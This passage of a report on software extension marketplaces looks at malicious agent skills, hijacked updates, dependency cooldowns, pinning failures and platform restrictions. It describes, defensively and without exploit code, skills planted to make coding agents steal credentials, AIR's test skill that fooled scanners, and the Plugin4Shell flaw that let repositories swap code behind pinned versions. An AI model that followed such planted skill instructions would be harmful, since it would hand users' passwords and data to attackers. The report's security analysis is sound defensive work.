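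Chen and colleagues also scanned the instruction files of 138,133 real skills and flagged 1.75 percent. Most of the highest-scoring skills were legitimate security tools. But the scan didn't cover the skills' separate scripts, where attackers often put malicious code, so the skills it didn't flag could still be malicious.

### What review has achieved

The best evidence that review helps comes from the older stores. Google removed thousands of malicious extensions within minutes, and users of Google Play encountered fewer unwanted apps than users of most alternatives. It is plausible but unproven that review helps on ClawHub. Its scanner can recognize most malware of the ClawHavoc type, which had made up almost all of the known malicious skills, but nobody seems to have published the number of victims before and after scanning began.

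Review also makes attackers do more work. The TradingView skills used a new server and different malware from the earlier campaign, and omnicogg's author had to disguise the file. The extra work is small, though, and new skills were still sending traffic to the first campaign's server more than three months after researchers exposed it. An attacker whose account is banned can open another if accounts are free.

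Limiting how many extensions each account can publish could further hinder attackers. Google Assistant allowed each developer account 12 apps, while Alexa had no limit. Under a 12-skill cap, the 569 malicious skills that two accounts published on ClawHub would have required at least 48 accounts. The cap would have little effect if anyone could open 48 accounts in an afternoon, so ClawHub would need to charge a fee or check identities. Either requirement would also deter some hobbyists, who write many of the useful extensions.

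Store review has done least about harm that begins after approval and about advice slanted in the publisher's favor. Longer tests would catch some delayed attacks, but an attacker can always wait longer than the reviewer. For slanted advice, a marketplace must set a rule on what publishers have to disclose before a scanner can enforce it.

### Open registries and curated directories

Marketplaces for agent extensions vary in how much they check. Skills.rest and skillsmp.com list skills without requiring a security review, while ClawHub scans what publishers submit. OpenAI and Anthropic each choose what to list in their own directories. Anthropic's documentation on skills, as Liu, Wang and colleagues quote it, advises people to "install only from trusted sources" and "thoroughly audit untrusted skills". The bicycle shop has nobody who could do such an audit, so it would benefit from a directory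 that audited skills properly.

The skill counts above don't show whether the labs' directories are safer, and Liu, Chen and colleagues explicitly left out official collections. The closest figure they cite is for OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers custom versions of ChatGPT made by third parties. Shen and colleagues examined 755,297 of these and found that 2,051, or 0.27 percent, violated policy. That figure is a poor guide to how many malicious extensions a curated directory would contain, because the store was far larger and the violations included harmful content as well as privacy leaks.

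Still, a small directory can review applications more closely. With 20 applications a week, Sentry's scanner would raise about five false alarms, few enough for a person to examine each one. The directory could therefore use a strict scanner that would raise too many false alarms for ClawHub to check. It could also ask publishers to prove who they are and explain why a tool needs each kind of access.

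A carefully reviewed directory has the disadvantage of offering fewer extensions. If it has no approved connector for the shop's accounting software, the administrator may install one from an open registry, where the directory's review will not help. People may also trust a listed extension more than its review justifies. An administrator comparing directories should check whether a change to a tool's description requires new approval, and whether the operator ever retests services that run on a publisher's server.

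## What protects users when a trusted extension turns malicious?

A marketplace reviews the version that an author submits, but the bicycle shop may run a later one. Waiting a week before installing each update would have avoided four of the six malicious updates timed below. It would not have helped against the new owner of a group of WordPress plugins, who planted a back door and left it unused for eight months. Removing a bad version from the marketplace usually leaves installed copies running.

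### Four routes to a malicious update

Sometimes an extension's own author adds the malicious code. In September 2025 a developer published postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It was an MCP server that let agents send email through the Postmark delivery service, so the bicycle shop might well have used it. According to Koi, 15 versions worked as described, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the author a hidden copy of every outgoing message.

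The Hacker News reported that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later. Postmark had a genuine MCP server of the same name on GitHub, and said it had no involvement with the npm package. Users were probably trusting Postmark's name more than the developer's record. Koi instead presented the case as a respected developer betraying users, and warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious.

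Other attackers do wait until people have installed an extension before making it malicious. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that the security company Zenity found in 2026 on skills.sh, a registry for agent skills. The attackers published harmless copies of existing skills under similar names, waited for the copies to gain installs, and then added instructions for agents to collect passwords and cloud credentials. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but that total includes repeat installs, so the number of victims is unknown.

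Attackers can also steal an honest publisher's account. Cyberhaven sells software that stops company data from leaking, including a Chrome extension. On 24 December 2024, an attacker phished a Cyberhaven employee's Chrome Web Store credentials, then used them to publish a malicious version of the extension. TechRadar's *Google Chrome extensions targeted by hackers to steal user passwords* reports that the code was active from 1:32 a.m. UTC on 25 December until 2:50 a.m. the next day, a little over 25 hours. It affected browsers that updated automatically during that time.

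A buyer can acquire an extension legally and then abuse it. Essential Plugin was a portfolio of more than 30 WordPress plugins with a combined 400,000 installations, according to InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026). According to Austin Ginder's reconstruction in anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*, the original team sold the business in early 2025, after their revenue had fallen by 35 to 45 percent. Ginder, who maintains WordPress sites for clients, reports that it sold for a six-figure sum on Flippa, a public marketplace for websites and software.

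The new owner's first change, on 8 August 2025, added 191 lines of code, including a back door. The release notes described the change as a compatibility check. Nothing visible happened until 5 April 2026, when the owner's server began sending malicious code to sites that used the plugins. The code inserted spam that only Google's crawler could see, so site owners had little chance of noticing it.

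Buying access to users this way is cheap. In a case that Ginder cites, a buyer paid $15,000 in 2017 for a plugin with 200,000 installations, or 7.5 cents each, and used it to insert payday loan spam. At the lowest six-figure price, $100,000, Essential Plugin would have cost 25 cents per installation.

Finally, someone can take over a repository that its author has abandoned. Many marketplaces list a skill by linking to its author's repository, so whoever controls the repository controls what new users receive. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* summarizes earlier AIR research in which such takeovers affected 925 skills used by 134,000 agents. AIR presents this as a demonstration of how easy the takeovers are, and the figures are not evidence that anyone lost data.

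AIR, which sells agent security, wrote that it had "seized control" of more than 26,000 agents with a skill it had planted as a test. According to The Hacker News' *Fake AI Agent Skill Passed Security* (2026), the skill only collected each user's email address, and every scanner AIR tried had rated it safe.

### Stronger logins stop only some takeovers

Publisher authentication is how a marketplace confirms who is uploading a new version. A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, works well against stolen passwords. Wordfence's *Developer Accounts Compromised Due to Credential Reuse in WordPress.org Supply Chain Attack* (2024) describes attackers who got into developers' accounts through reused passwords. A second factor would probably have kept most of them out.

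A second login factor might not have prevented the Cyberhaven breach. According to DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025), the phishing email led someone to authorize a malicious third-party application. Once authorized, an application can act without logging in as that person, so it may never have to provide the second factor. The attacker behind the malicious Nx Console update did not need a password either, because malware had copied a contributor's login token.

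The two largest package registries, npm and PyPI (the main registry for Python), have faced both problems and have tightened their login and publishing rules in recent years. Even so, worms spread through npm in late 2025 by stealing maintainers' credentials and using them to publish infected versions of other packages. Attackers also published malicious versions of TanStack packages in May 2026, so the rules evidently didn't block every method of attack.

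A better measure of how well the new rules worked would be the share of active publishers who lost control of an account, before and after the rules took effect. The number of infected packages would not show this, because a worm can infect many packages after one theft. A year with a single successful worm could therefore look worse than a year with dozens of separate takeovers. The share would also need to be broken down by whether the attacker used a password, a token or an authorized application. If password thefts fell while token thefts rose by the same amount, the rules would only have shifted attackers from passwords to tokens.

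Agent skills are now part of the same cycle. In a campaign called TrojanPony, attackers hid malware in imitations of popular skills for coding agents. 自由時報's *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026) reported that the malware stole developers' credentials, which the attackers used to infect more software projects. By 26 November 2026, the affected repositories included 20 that belonged to legitimate developers.

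Requiring a second person to approve each release is a stronger control, because one stolen password or token is no longer enough to publish one. Nx Console did not require this. Many extensions, however, have only one developer, who has nobody to ask for approval.

Another option is code signing, in which the developer signs each release with a private key and the user's software rejects releases without a valid signature. The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* points out that WordPress doesn't require this. The same week that WordPress.org closed the Essential Plugin listings, attackers also compromised Smart Slider 3 Pro, a plugin with more than 800,000 installations, through its update system. Signing could have blocked that attack if the key was stored outside the update system.

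None of this stops a malicious author or a new owner, who can log in, approve releases and sign them legitimately. Wordfence (2026) attributes the Essential Plugin back door to the sale itself. WordPress.org does not review changes of ownership or tell users about them.

A marketplace could instead treat a new owner as a new publisher by pausing automatic updates, notifying users and closely examining the new owner's first release. At Essential Plugin, that release contained the back door, so the review would have covered the malicious code. But a seller could hide the sale by handing over the old login, so a marketplace would need to ban such transfers and look for signs of them, such as new contact details or a new payment account.

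### Would waiting a week help?

A delay rule, or cooldown, makes an installer ignore any version that is less than a set number of days old. Schneider explains in *Dependency cooldowns* that automated build systems install a popular package's new version within minutes, so attackers do most of their damage before anyone raises the alarm. Users who wait can see the warning before they install the malicious version.

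*Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites software engineer William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which could reach users for less than a week. Woodruff estimated that a 14-day wait would have prevented all but one of the ten. The sample is small, so even if the attacks were selected at random, the true share with a window under a week could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

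The table applies the same test to six malicious updates, including three from the earlier discussion of code editors. The times run from release to removal, containment or a public warning.

| Malicious update | Time available to the attacker | Avoided by a 7-day wait? | Avoided by a 14-day wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx Console, May 2026 | 36 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | About 11 hours | Yes | Yes |
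| Cyberhaven, December 2024 | About 25 hours | Yes | Yes |
| GlassWorm's first wave, October 2025 | About 4 days | Yes | Yes |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | About 9 days | No | Yes |
| Essential Plugin, August 2025 to April 2026 | 242 days | No | No |

A seven-day wait would have avoided four of the six attacks, and a 14-day wait five. These shares probably overstate the protection, because undiscovered attacks, which have the longest windows, can't appear in this table or in Woodruff's list. The Cursor case also depends on the installer getting accurate release dates, which an intruder who controls the marketplace might be able to falsify.

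Waiting to install a new version can reduce the damage even if the wait is too short to prevent it. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public malware record for postmark-mcp, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version. If users removed that version when the record appeared, one who had installed it immediately would have exposed nine days of email, and one who had waited seven days would have exposed two. A user with the same seven-day rule who discovered the package on 18 September could not have installed any version that day, because the oldest was only three days old.

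Koi says its software flagged postmark-mcp as soon as the malicious line appeared. If so, most of the nine days passed between detection and the public record, and a seven-day wait could have been enough with faster reporting.

Delay settings are becoming common for code packages. Willison noted in March 2026 that npm had added one the month before, while pip, the usual installer for Python, accepted only a fixed date that users had to keep changing. These settings can also fail without warning, as the Nx contributor's seven-day rule did.

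The main drawback of delaying updates is that genuine fixes arrive late too. On WordPress, attackers start exploiting the most heavily targeted flaws within hours of disclosure, so a site that holds back every update for a week could stay exposed for most of that time. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* also points out that a delay doesn't protect against ordinary programming mistakes, which can go unnoticed long after the waiting period ends.

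Security fixes should go through immediately only if someone other than the extension's author grants the exemption, such as a marketplace reviewer who has confirmed that the new version repairs a known flaw and changes little else. If authors could label their own releases as security fixes, attackers would label malicious releases the same way.

### Who finds the attack if everyone waits?

insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, objects that Woodruff's figures come from a world in which most people do not wait. If everyone waited, nobody knows how long attacks would take to discover. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, adds a complaint about fairness, since those who wait depend on other people to install first and suffer the consequences.

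How serious this is depends on who discovers attacks. Suppose 1,000 people a day would normally install a new version, and a malicious one is discovered only after 1,000 people have installed it. Without delays, discovery takes one day. If 90 percent of people wait a week, only 100 a day install it at first, so 700 have it after seven days. Then those who waited start to install it, and the total reaches 1,000 about seven hours later. There are just as many victims, and discovery takes more than six days longer.

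If a scanner finds the attack after one day, however many people have installed it, the same delay cuts the number of victims from 1,000 to 100. If everybody waits, there are no victims.

The known cases are closer to the scanner example. At Nx, a maintainer noticed an email about an unplanned release. Cyberhaven's own security team discovered the malicious extension, and Koi's software detected postmark-mcp because its behavior changed between versions. None of these discoveries required many victims, but Datadog cautions that scanners can only detect attacks that someone has written a suitable rule for.

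The Essential Plugin case supports the objection better. The back door was in public code for eight months, and WordPress.org closed the plugins only after the attacker had started to use it. If delays became standard, more attackers would probably leave their code dormant, and a longer waiting period would not solve that. Dormancy also has disadvantages for attackers, because it gives researchers more time to find the code and users more time to uninstall the extension before the attack begins.

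Paterson instead proposes that the registry hold every new release in a public queue for a few days before anyone can install it. Scanners could examine the code during that time, so detecting an attack would not depend on some users installing the release first. The registry could also notify all of a package's maintainers, who would recognize a release they had not planned. That would make stolen publishing credentials much less useful, since any maintainer who read the notice could report the release.

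A queue would probably have stopped the Nx Console attack, because a maintainer recognized the unauthorized release within minutes. It would have helped less against postmark-mcp, whose only apparent maintainer was the attacker. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that waiting can provide time but can't create trust. Sonatype sells a competing product that quarantines suspicious releases, but its point holds for any delay, including one that a registry imposes, because somebody still has to examine the code during the wait.

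### Plugin4Shell: when agents didn't check the pin

Pinning protects users more than a delay does, because it keeps them on one reviewed version until someone chooses to change it. In principle, it protects against all four routes. Users who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would not have received the line of code that copied their email.

Version pinning should protect users when a plugin turns malicious, but four coding agents failed to enforce it. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that marketplaces pin a plugin by recording a 40-character fingerprint of one exact version of its code. In September 2026, AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code without the user clicking on anything, and the agent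 would report a normal installation of the reviewed version.

The simple fix is for the agent to compute the fingerprint of each plugin it downloads and stop if the fingerprint doesn't match the pin. Only the agent can make this check reliably, because the substitution happens after the marketplace has provided the pin. AIR notes that a marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on services that reject it, such as GitHub. But that would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and it wouldn't protect Gemini CLI, where the check failed in a slightly different way.

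Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the makers' own release notes and other public pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Status | What the maker had published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes that do not mention the fix. Anthropic confirmed it to AIR |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin versions |
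| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No matching changelog entry |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Notice that consumer users were moving to another product |

Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four companies, and no entry for the flaw in the standard public catalogue. The evidence for the Claude Code fix is weaker than for the Codex one because it rests on AIR's report of what Anthropic said. Someone who reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to update quickly. GitHub stated in its documentation that later changes to a repository could not affect a pinned Copilot plugin, which was untrue if AIR's finding was correct.

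Plugin4Shell is a researchers' demonstration, not evidence that anyone was harmed. AIR also has a commercial interest, and said that customers of its own marketplace were not affected. But the public Codex change supports its account, and the mistake is easy to understand. Four development teams each assumed that requesting a particular version guaranteed receiving it.

Some plugins have no pin to check. A month before AIR's report, Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) warned that Claude Code plugins could update without a pin, so anyone who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was in its repository at that moment. This is compatible with AIR's account because a marketplace's catalogue can include a pin but doesn't have to. Administrators therefore need to know whether the marketplace pins its plugins and whether the agent verifies the pins.

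Pinning also postpones the decision whether to trust an update. A site owner who had pinned an Essential Plugin product to its last clean version would have been safe until someone approved the next one. The reviewer would have had to spot a back door among 191 new lines in an update with a harmless description. A site owner who never approves updates also misses the fixes that older versions need. Pinning and delays are most useful together, with the pinned version changing only after a waiting period and a review of the changes.

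### Copies that survive removal

When Koi contacted the developer of postmark-mcp, the developer deleted the package from npm without replying. This prevented new installations but left the package on computers that already had it, where it could continue to copy email. Koi guessed that about 300 organizations were using it, assuming that 20 percent of 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use. The Hacker News reported 1,643 total downloads. Neither figure measures how many copies were still running after the deletion.

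The best evidence on what happens to installed copies comes from WordPress. In *Mistrust Plugins You Must*, Kasturi, Fuller and colleagues examined nightly backups of 410,122 sites from 2012 to 2020 and found 47,337 malicious plugin installations on 24,931 of the sites, about 6 percent. Many of these plugins were harmless until attackers broke into the site by another route and infected them.

| Where the malicious plugin came from | Affected sites | Removed at least one | Still infected at the end |
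|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate marketplace | 1,345 | 24.1% | 81.0% |
| Pirated copy of a paid plugin | 5,244 | 6.7% | 95.4% |
| Placed on the site by an attacker | 1,201 | 14.1% | 88.8% |
| Harmless plugin infected later | 18,034 | 12.1% | 93.6% |
| All affected sites | 24,931 | 10.8% | 94.6% |

(A site can appear in several rows. It can also count as both cleaned and infected, if its owner removed one malicious plugin but missed another or the site became infected again.)

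Site owners were more likely to remove a malicious plugin if it came from a legitimate marketplace. Sites that had removed one of these plugins were also the least likely to be reinfected, at 9.9 percent compared with 17.8 percent of sites that had removed a pirated plugin. Kasturi and colleagues credit the low reinfection rate to the communities around those marketplaces, which identify bad plugins so that the marketplace can withdraw them or force their developers to remove the malicious code. People who install pirated plugins may also be less careful, which may explain part of the difference. But four fifths of the affected marketplace customers still had a malicious plugin at the end of the study.

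Malicious plugins from legitimate marketplaces remained on a site for a median of about 204 days. The true figure is higher, because many were still running when the study ended. All the sites belonged to customers of CodeGuard, a backup service, so their owners had paid for some protection. Owners without such a service might do worse.

The marketplace can act for owners who do nothing. On 8 April 2026, the day after closing the Essential Plugin listings, WordPress.org forced an update onto sites that used the plugins. The update disabled the back door but did not undo what the attacker had already done. Ginder found that the malicious code had also copied itself into the site's main settings file, which the update did not change, and that the site was still serving spam to Google. Daily backups showed that this file had almost tripled in size on 6 April, two days before the forced update.

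Google can remotely disable a Chrome extension that it has identified as malware, even when there is no clean version to install. Users don't have to notice a warning, which the WordPress figures suggest most would miss. Still, withdrawing a bad version does not stop every copy at once. Cyberhaven says it removed the malicious version within an hour of detecting it at 11:54 p.m., but TechRadar reports that the code remained active until 2:50 a.m., about two hours after that hour ended.

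Agent skills often lack both of these controls. GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed the cloned skills within 12 hours after Zenity reported them, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. But people who had already installed one had to delete it themselves, because the registry has no control over a skill once someone has downloaded it.

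Deleting a malicious skill's original repository leaves its forks (copies made by other GitHub users) in place, and someone may find one through a search and install it. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) reports AIR's count of 487 repositories affected by TrojanPony, of which 413 were surviving forks. One of the malicious skills was still listed on skills.sh on 26 November, with a pass from all three of the site's scanners.

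Harness makers can block an extension that turns malicious more easily than registries can, because the harness loads the skill each time. It could compare each extension's fingerprint with a list of known malicious versions and refuse to load a match, wherever the user got the copy. An attacker could avoid an exact match by changing a single character, so the list would also need to cover close variants and the addresses from which malicious skills fetch their instructions. Attackers can change those addresses too. The Essential Plugin malware looked up its server's current address on the Ethereum blockchain, which let the attacker move to a new server without touching the infected sites.

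Remote control over installed extensions creates its own risk. An intruder who took over a forced-update system could send malware to every user at once, as the tampering with Cursor's marketplace suggests. A system that can only disable extensions is safer because it cannot add code, so the worst an intruder could do is switch off something useful. For the bicycle shop, losing its mail tool for a morning would be annoying but much less serious than sending customers' messages to a stranger. Marketplaces make mistakes, so the administrator should still get an explanation and a way to appeal when an extension is disabled.

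Disabling an extension can't retrieve what it has already taken. The Hacker News advised postmark-mcp users to replace any credentials that had passed through their email and to search their mail logs for the attacker's address. An agent's harness could record which accounts and files each extension had used, so the shop would know which passwords to change and which customers to warn.

If an extension runs on its author's server, the shop cannot delay or pin changes to it. The shop can still cut the extension off by cancelling its access token, which requires no action on the author's server. Salesforce and Salesloft cancelled the tokens for every Drift connection in August 2025, but the attackers had already spent ten days exporting data.

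## Did removing or restricting powerful interfaces reduce harm?

Cancelling a token or disabling an extension only helps once someone has noticed an attack. A platform can instead remove or restrict a feature that attackers rely on, so that no reviewer or user has to recognize the malicious extension. Use of such features has usually fallen sharply afterward. Email campaigns using Office macros dropped by about two thirds in eight months, and the number of Google Play apps reading text messages or call logs dropped by 98 percent. It is much harder to tell whether fewer people were harmed, because attackers found other methods and none of the five cases below has a reliable count of victims before and after the change.

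### Office macros: fewer campaigns, different files

A macro is a small program inside a document. An accountant might use one to build a monthly report, but criminals also emailed documents containing malicious macros, with a story that persuaded people to enable them. Enabling macros used to take one click on a warning bar. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes the new default, under which Office blocks macros in files from the internet and links to an explanation. Users can still get around the block, but it takes more effort.

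Microsoft announced the change in October 2021 for Excel 4.0 macros, an older type, and in February 2022 for VBA macros, the main type. It began the VBA rollout, reversed it after users complained, and then set a new start date of 27 July 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*.

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the email security vendor Proofpoint, compared attack campaigns in October 2021 and June 2022.

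| Method | Change in number of campaigns |
|---|---|
| VBA and Excel 4.0 macros | Down about 66% |
| Container files (such as ISO and RAR) and Windows shortcut files | Up nearly 175% |
| Shortcut files alone | Up 1,675% |

Computer Weekly reports that VBA campaigns fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June. Cybersecurity Dive reports almost 700 VBA campaigns in 2021, or about 58 a month, so October was not unusually busy, and June was still about 64 percent below that average.

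These counts stop a month before Microsoft restarted the VBA rollout, so the full block cannot have caused the fall. Attackers probably started to move away from macros when they heard the announcements, and the earlier change to Excel 4.0 macros and the partial rollout may have contributed. The decline continued, and by 2023 macros barely appeared in the research data that Cybersecurity Dive describes.

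Some attackers moved to container files because these could bypass the macro block. Office decides whether a file came from the internet by checking for a label called the Mark of the Web. A downloaded container had the label, but the document inside it often did not, so Office treated that document as local. Containers could also deliver malware without any macro.

Proofpoint's percentages don't show whether the total number of campaigns fell. Suppose there were 100 macro campaigns a month at the start and 66 disappeared. A 175 percent rise in container and shortcut campaigns would replace all 66 only if there had been about 38 or more of them a month to begin with. With fewer, the total would have fallen. Some campaigns may also belong in both groups, because a container can hold a document with a macro.

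Attackers kept changing methods after that. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found that by 2023 they had not settled on a reliable replacement and were constantly testing file types. The block therefore made them spend time and money on experiments. IBM later saw several groups turn to web links and PDF files, which are harder for companies to give up than macros in files from strangers. IBM suggested the groups chose them because no company can block every email with a link or a PDF.

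ClickFix, a more recent method, needs no attachment. A fake error message or job application persuades people to run the attacker's command themselves. Microsoft (2025) found that ClickFix was used in 47 percent of the attacks in a year of notifications from its Defender Experts service. Microsoft's incident response team, which sees different cases, attributed only 10 percent of its cases to all social engineering other than phishing. The ClickFix surge began in November 2024, more than two years after the macro change, and Microsoft does not link the two. Still, blocking macros can't protect people who can be persuaded to run an attacker's code another way.

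### Java and Flash: a click first, then removal

Java and Flash were plugins that let web pages run programs, games and video that browsers could not handle themselves. Both were installed on most computers and often had serious flaws. Criminals attacked them with exploit kits, which tried a series of known flaws on everyone whose browser loaded a hacked page or a malicious advertisement, even if the victim clicked on nothing.

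In the early 2010s, browser makers began to introduce click-to-run, which showed a grey box in place of plugin content and started the plugin only when the user clicked. This stopped silent attacks through invisible content. A permission prompt on every page would have interrupted users more, because most of them could ignore the box. Click-to-run worked less well when the page gave people a reason to click, such as a video they wanted to watch.

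Complete removal took much longer. In 2015, Chrome dropped the interface that the Java plugin used. Firefox followed in 2017, with an exception for Flash. Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020 and began blocking Flash content in January 2021.

By then most websites had stopped using Flash. Google reported in 2017 that the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a page with Flash each day had fallen from 80 to 17 percent in three years. Newer web standards let browsers play video and animation without a plugin, so the final removal affected far fewer people than it would have in 2014.

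Exploit kits also became much less common during those years. The end of plugins probably contributed, but browsers were also improving their sandboxes and automatic updates, and Angler, one of the most successful kits, disappeared in mid-2016, around the time of arrests in Russia. In 2018 some attackers got around click-to-run by putting Flash files inside Office documents, which could start the plugin without the browser.

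Old games and teaching materials stopped working for legitimate users. Companies with internal Java applications had to rewrite them or keep using an outdated browser, which brought its own risks.

### Google Play: 98 percent fewer apps with access

Android apps could read a user's text messages and call history if the user agreed. Text messages often contain one-time login codes, so a thief with someone's bank password could use a malicious app to get the code as well.

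In October 2018, Google announced new limits on apps' access to SMS and call logs (Google, 2018). According to XDA Developers' *Google's restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions*, only a user's default calling or texting app could have this access, with a few exceptions. Developers who wanted an exception had to declare why they needed it, and Google could remove apps that didn't comply.

In *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019*, Google product manager Ahn (2020) reported the 98 percent fall in apps with access to the data and said the remaining 2 percent needed it for their main function.

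The figure is a count of apps, so a messaging app with 100 million users counts the same as one with ten users. It also doesn't distinguish apps that had misused messages from those that merely had access to them. Ahn describes developers working with Google to update their apps, which suggests most were honest. Even so, removing an honest app's access limits the damage if someone later buys the app or steals its developer's account, as happened with the WordPress and Chrome extensions in earlier cases.

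Criminals found a substitute within about three months of the rule taking effect in March 2019. ESET (2019), a security company, discovered fake apps for a Turkish cryptocurrency exchange that asked to read notifications instead of text messages. A phone normally displays a new text as a notification, so the apps could often still see the code. They could also dismiss the notification, which made the theft harder to notice.

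This route limited attackers to the text that fitted in the notification, but it also gave them some codes sent by email. When ESET reported the apps on Google Play, the first had just over 50 installs and the second fewer than 50, though later apps may have had more.

The rule also applied only to Google Play, so Android still let apps from other sources request access to text messages. Ahn reports that Google's malware scanner blocked more than 1.9 billion malware installs from outside the store in 2019, but does not say how many of those apps requested that access.

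Some useful features disappeared. XDA Developers' *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions* gives the example of Cerberus, an anti-theft app that let people control a lost phone by text when it had no internet connection. ACR Call Recorder could no longer match recordings to phone numbers. Tasker, an automation app, kept its access after its developer appealed and Google added an exception for such apps.

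### Manifest V3: old malware in a new browser

Under Chrome's earlier rules, Manifest V2, an extension could download new code from its author's server after Google had reviewed it. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) lists three main changes in Manifest V3. Extensions must include all their code in the package, they can't run text as code, and they can no longer intercept and change web traffic. Google announced Manifest V3 in 2019 and planned to finish the transition in 2025.

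Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024), in *Manifest V3 Unveiled*, tested how much this would hinder attackers. They collected 517 extensions confirmed to be malicious, converted them automatically to the new format, and ran each one in a browser. They counted an extension as still working if it loaded and tried to contact a known malicious address.

Only 154 of the 517 extensions (29.8 percent) passed this test. The researchers then changed the extensions to bring in outside code through the web page instead of running it in the extension, which raised the total to 290 (56.1 percent). Manifest V3's checks covered the code inside the package but not what a page loaded after the extension had altered it.

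The first result probably makes Manifest V3 look too effective. The converter couldn't handle every extension, and Pantelaios and Kapravelos say that harmless extensions were just as likely to break. Without a figure for harmless extensions, we can't tell which failures came from the security rules and which came from the conversion. A real attacker would also rewrite the extension by hand. However, contacting a malicious address doesn't prove that an extension could still do everything it did before.

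In the paper's table, 87.8 percent is the share of the 517 extensions that contained eval, a function that runs text as code. The figure does not support the paper's claim that Manifest V3 removed 87.8 percent of the interfaces related to malicious behaviour.

Real attackers have adapted as well. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* studied malware posing as AI tools and found extensions operating under the new rules that stole data and redirected users. The paper does not establish whether such extensions have become more or less common. An attacker who steals a developer's account can also put malicious code in the package, where the rules allow it.

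The change has still made review more useful, because Google can inspect all the code that an extension should need. The bigger dispute is about ad blockers. They used to examine each request and decide whether to stop it, but now they give Chrome a list of rules in advance and Chrome applies them. Developers objected that the lists were limited in size and harder to keep up to date, and that they could no longer try new blocking methods. Firefox adopted Manifest V3 but kept the older kind of blocking.

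Google earns most of its money from advertising, so its critics have reason to question its motives. They can also argue on security grounds that ad blockers can stop malicious advertisements, which Microsoft (2025) lists among the ways attackers got into its customers' systems. They can add that removing blocking does little to stop spying, because an extension with permission can still observe web traffic. Google's supporters can reply that letting an extension intercept and change all of a user's web traffic is risky. None of this evidence shows whether users as a whole have become safer.

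### ChatGPT plugins: a withdrawal that widened access

OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. A plugin connected ChatGPT to an outside service, such as a travel site, and placed a description of that service in the model's context. OpenAI said in the announcement that its testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent email and misuse the information they received.

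OpenAI put tighter limits on the two plugins it ran itself. Its browser could retrieve pages but not submit forms, and its tool for running code had no internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that blocking internet access made the code tool less useful but considered it the right initial choice.

OpenAI withdrew the whole plugin system in 2024. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum, users could not start new plugin conversations from 19 March and could continue existing ones only until 9 April. The reason was apparently commercial, as Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said plugins lacked "product market fit", meaning that too few people wanted them. Some developers were angry at losing a product they had just built for.

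OpenAI published no measure of harm from before or after it replaced ChatGPT plugins with GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins. An attacker who had relied on a plugin could therefore have built a GPT with similar access, but there is no public count of how many did.

*What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026) reports that OpenAI later added connectors for work data and third-party apps in 2025, and renamed its app directory the Plugin Directory in July 2026. Timms's company sells a plugin, but OpenAI's own pages support this account. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can now combine skills with connected apps and start work in response to events such as a change to a document. Many apps can also make changes in the services they connect to.

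Access grew, but customers got better tools to limit it. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes settings that let administrators give an app read-only access, require approval before it makes changes, and keep any actions the developer adds later switched off. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI has also reviewed third-party apps before listing them since it opened submissions in December 2025.

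New plugins and apps are generally off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enables them, but apps are on by default in the Business plan. The bicycle shop, which has no security staff, would probably choose the Business plan and so start with the more permissive setting. OpenAI also doesn't verify custom apps, and a marketplace that an administrator imports from GitHub can update every day, which may bring back the risk of malicious updates.

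### Comparing the evidence

| Restriction | What happened to the restricted feature | What is known about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Office macros | Campaigns fell by about 66% | Other file types rose, and nobody counted infections in the same study |
| Java and Flash plugins | Daily exposure to Flash fell from 80% to 17% of desktop Chrome users, before its removal | Exploit kits declined, but arrests and safer browsers may explain part of this |
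| Google Play limits | Apps with access fell by 98% | A substitute appeared within months, with few known installs |
| Manifest V3 | 29.8% of old malicious extensions worked after conversion and 56.1% after further changes | The test had no users, and attackers have adapted |
| ChatGPT plugins | OpenAI closed the feature | No published measure, and the replacements could do at least as much |

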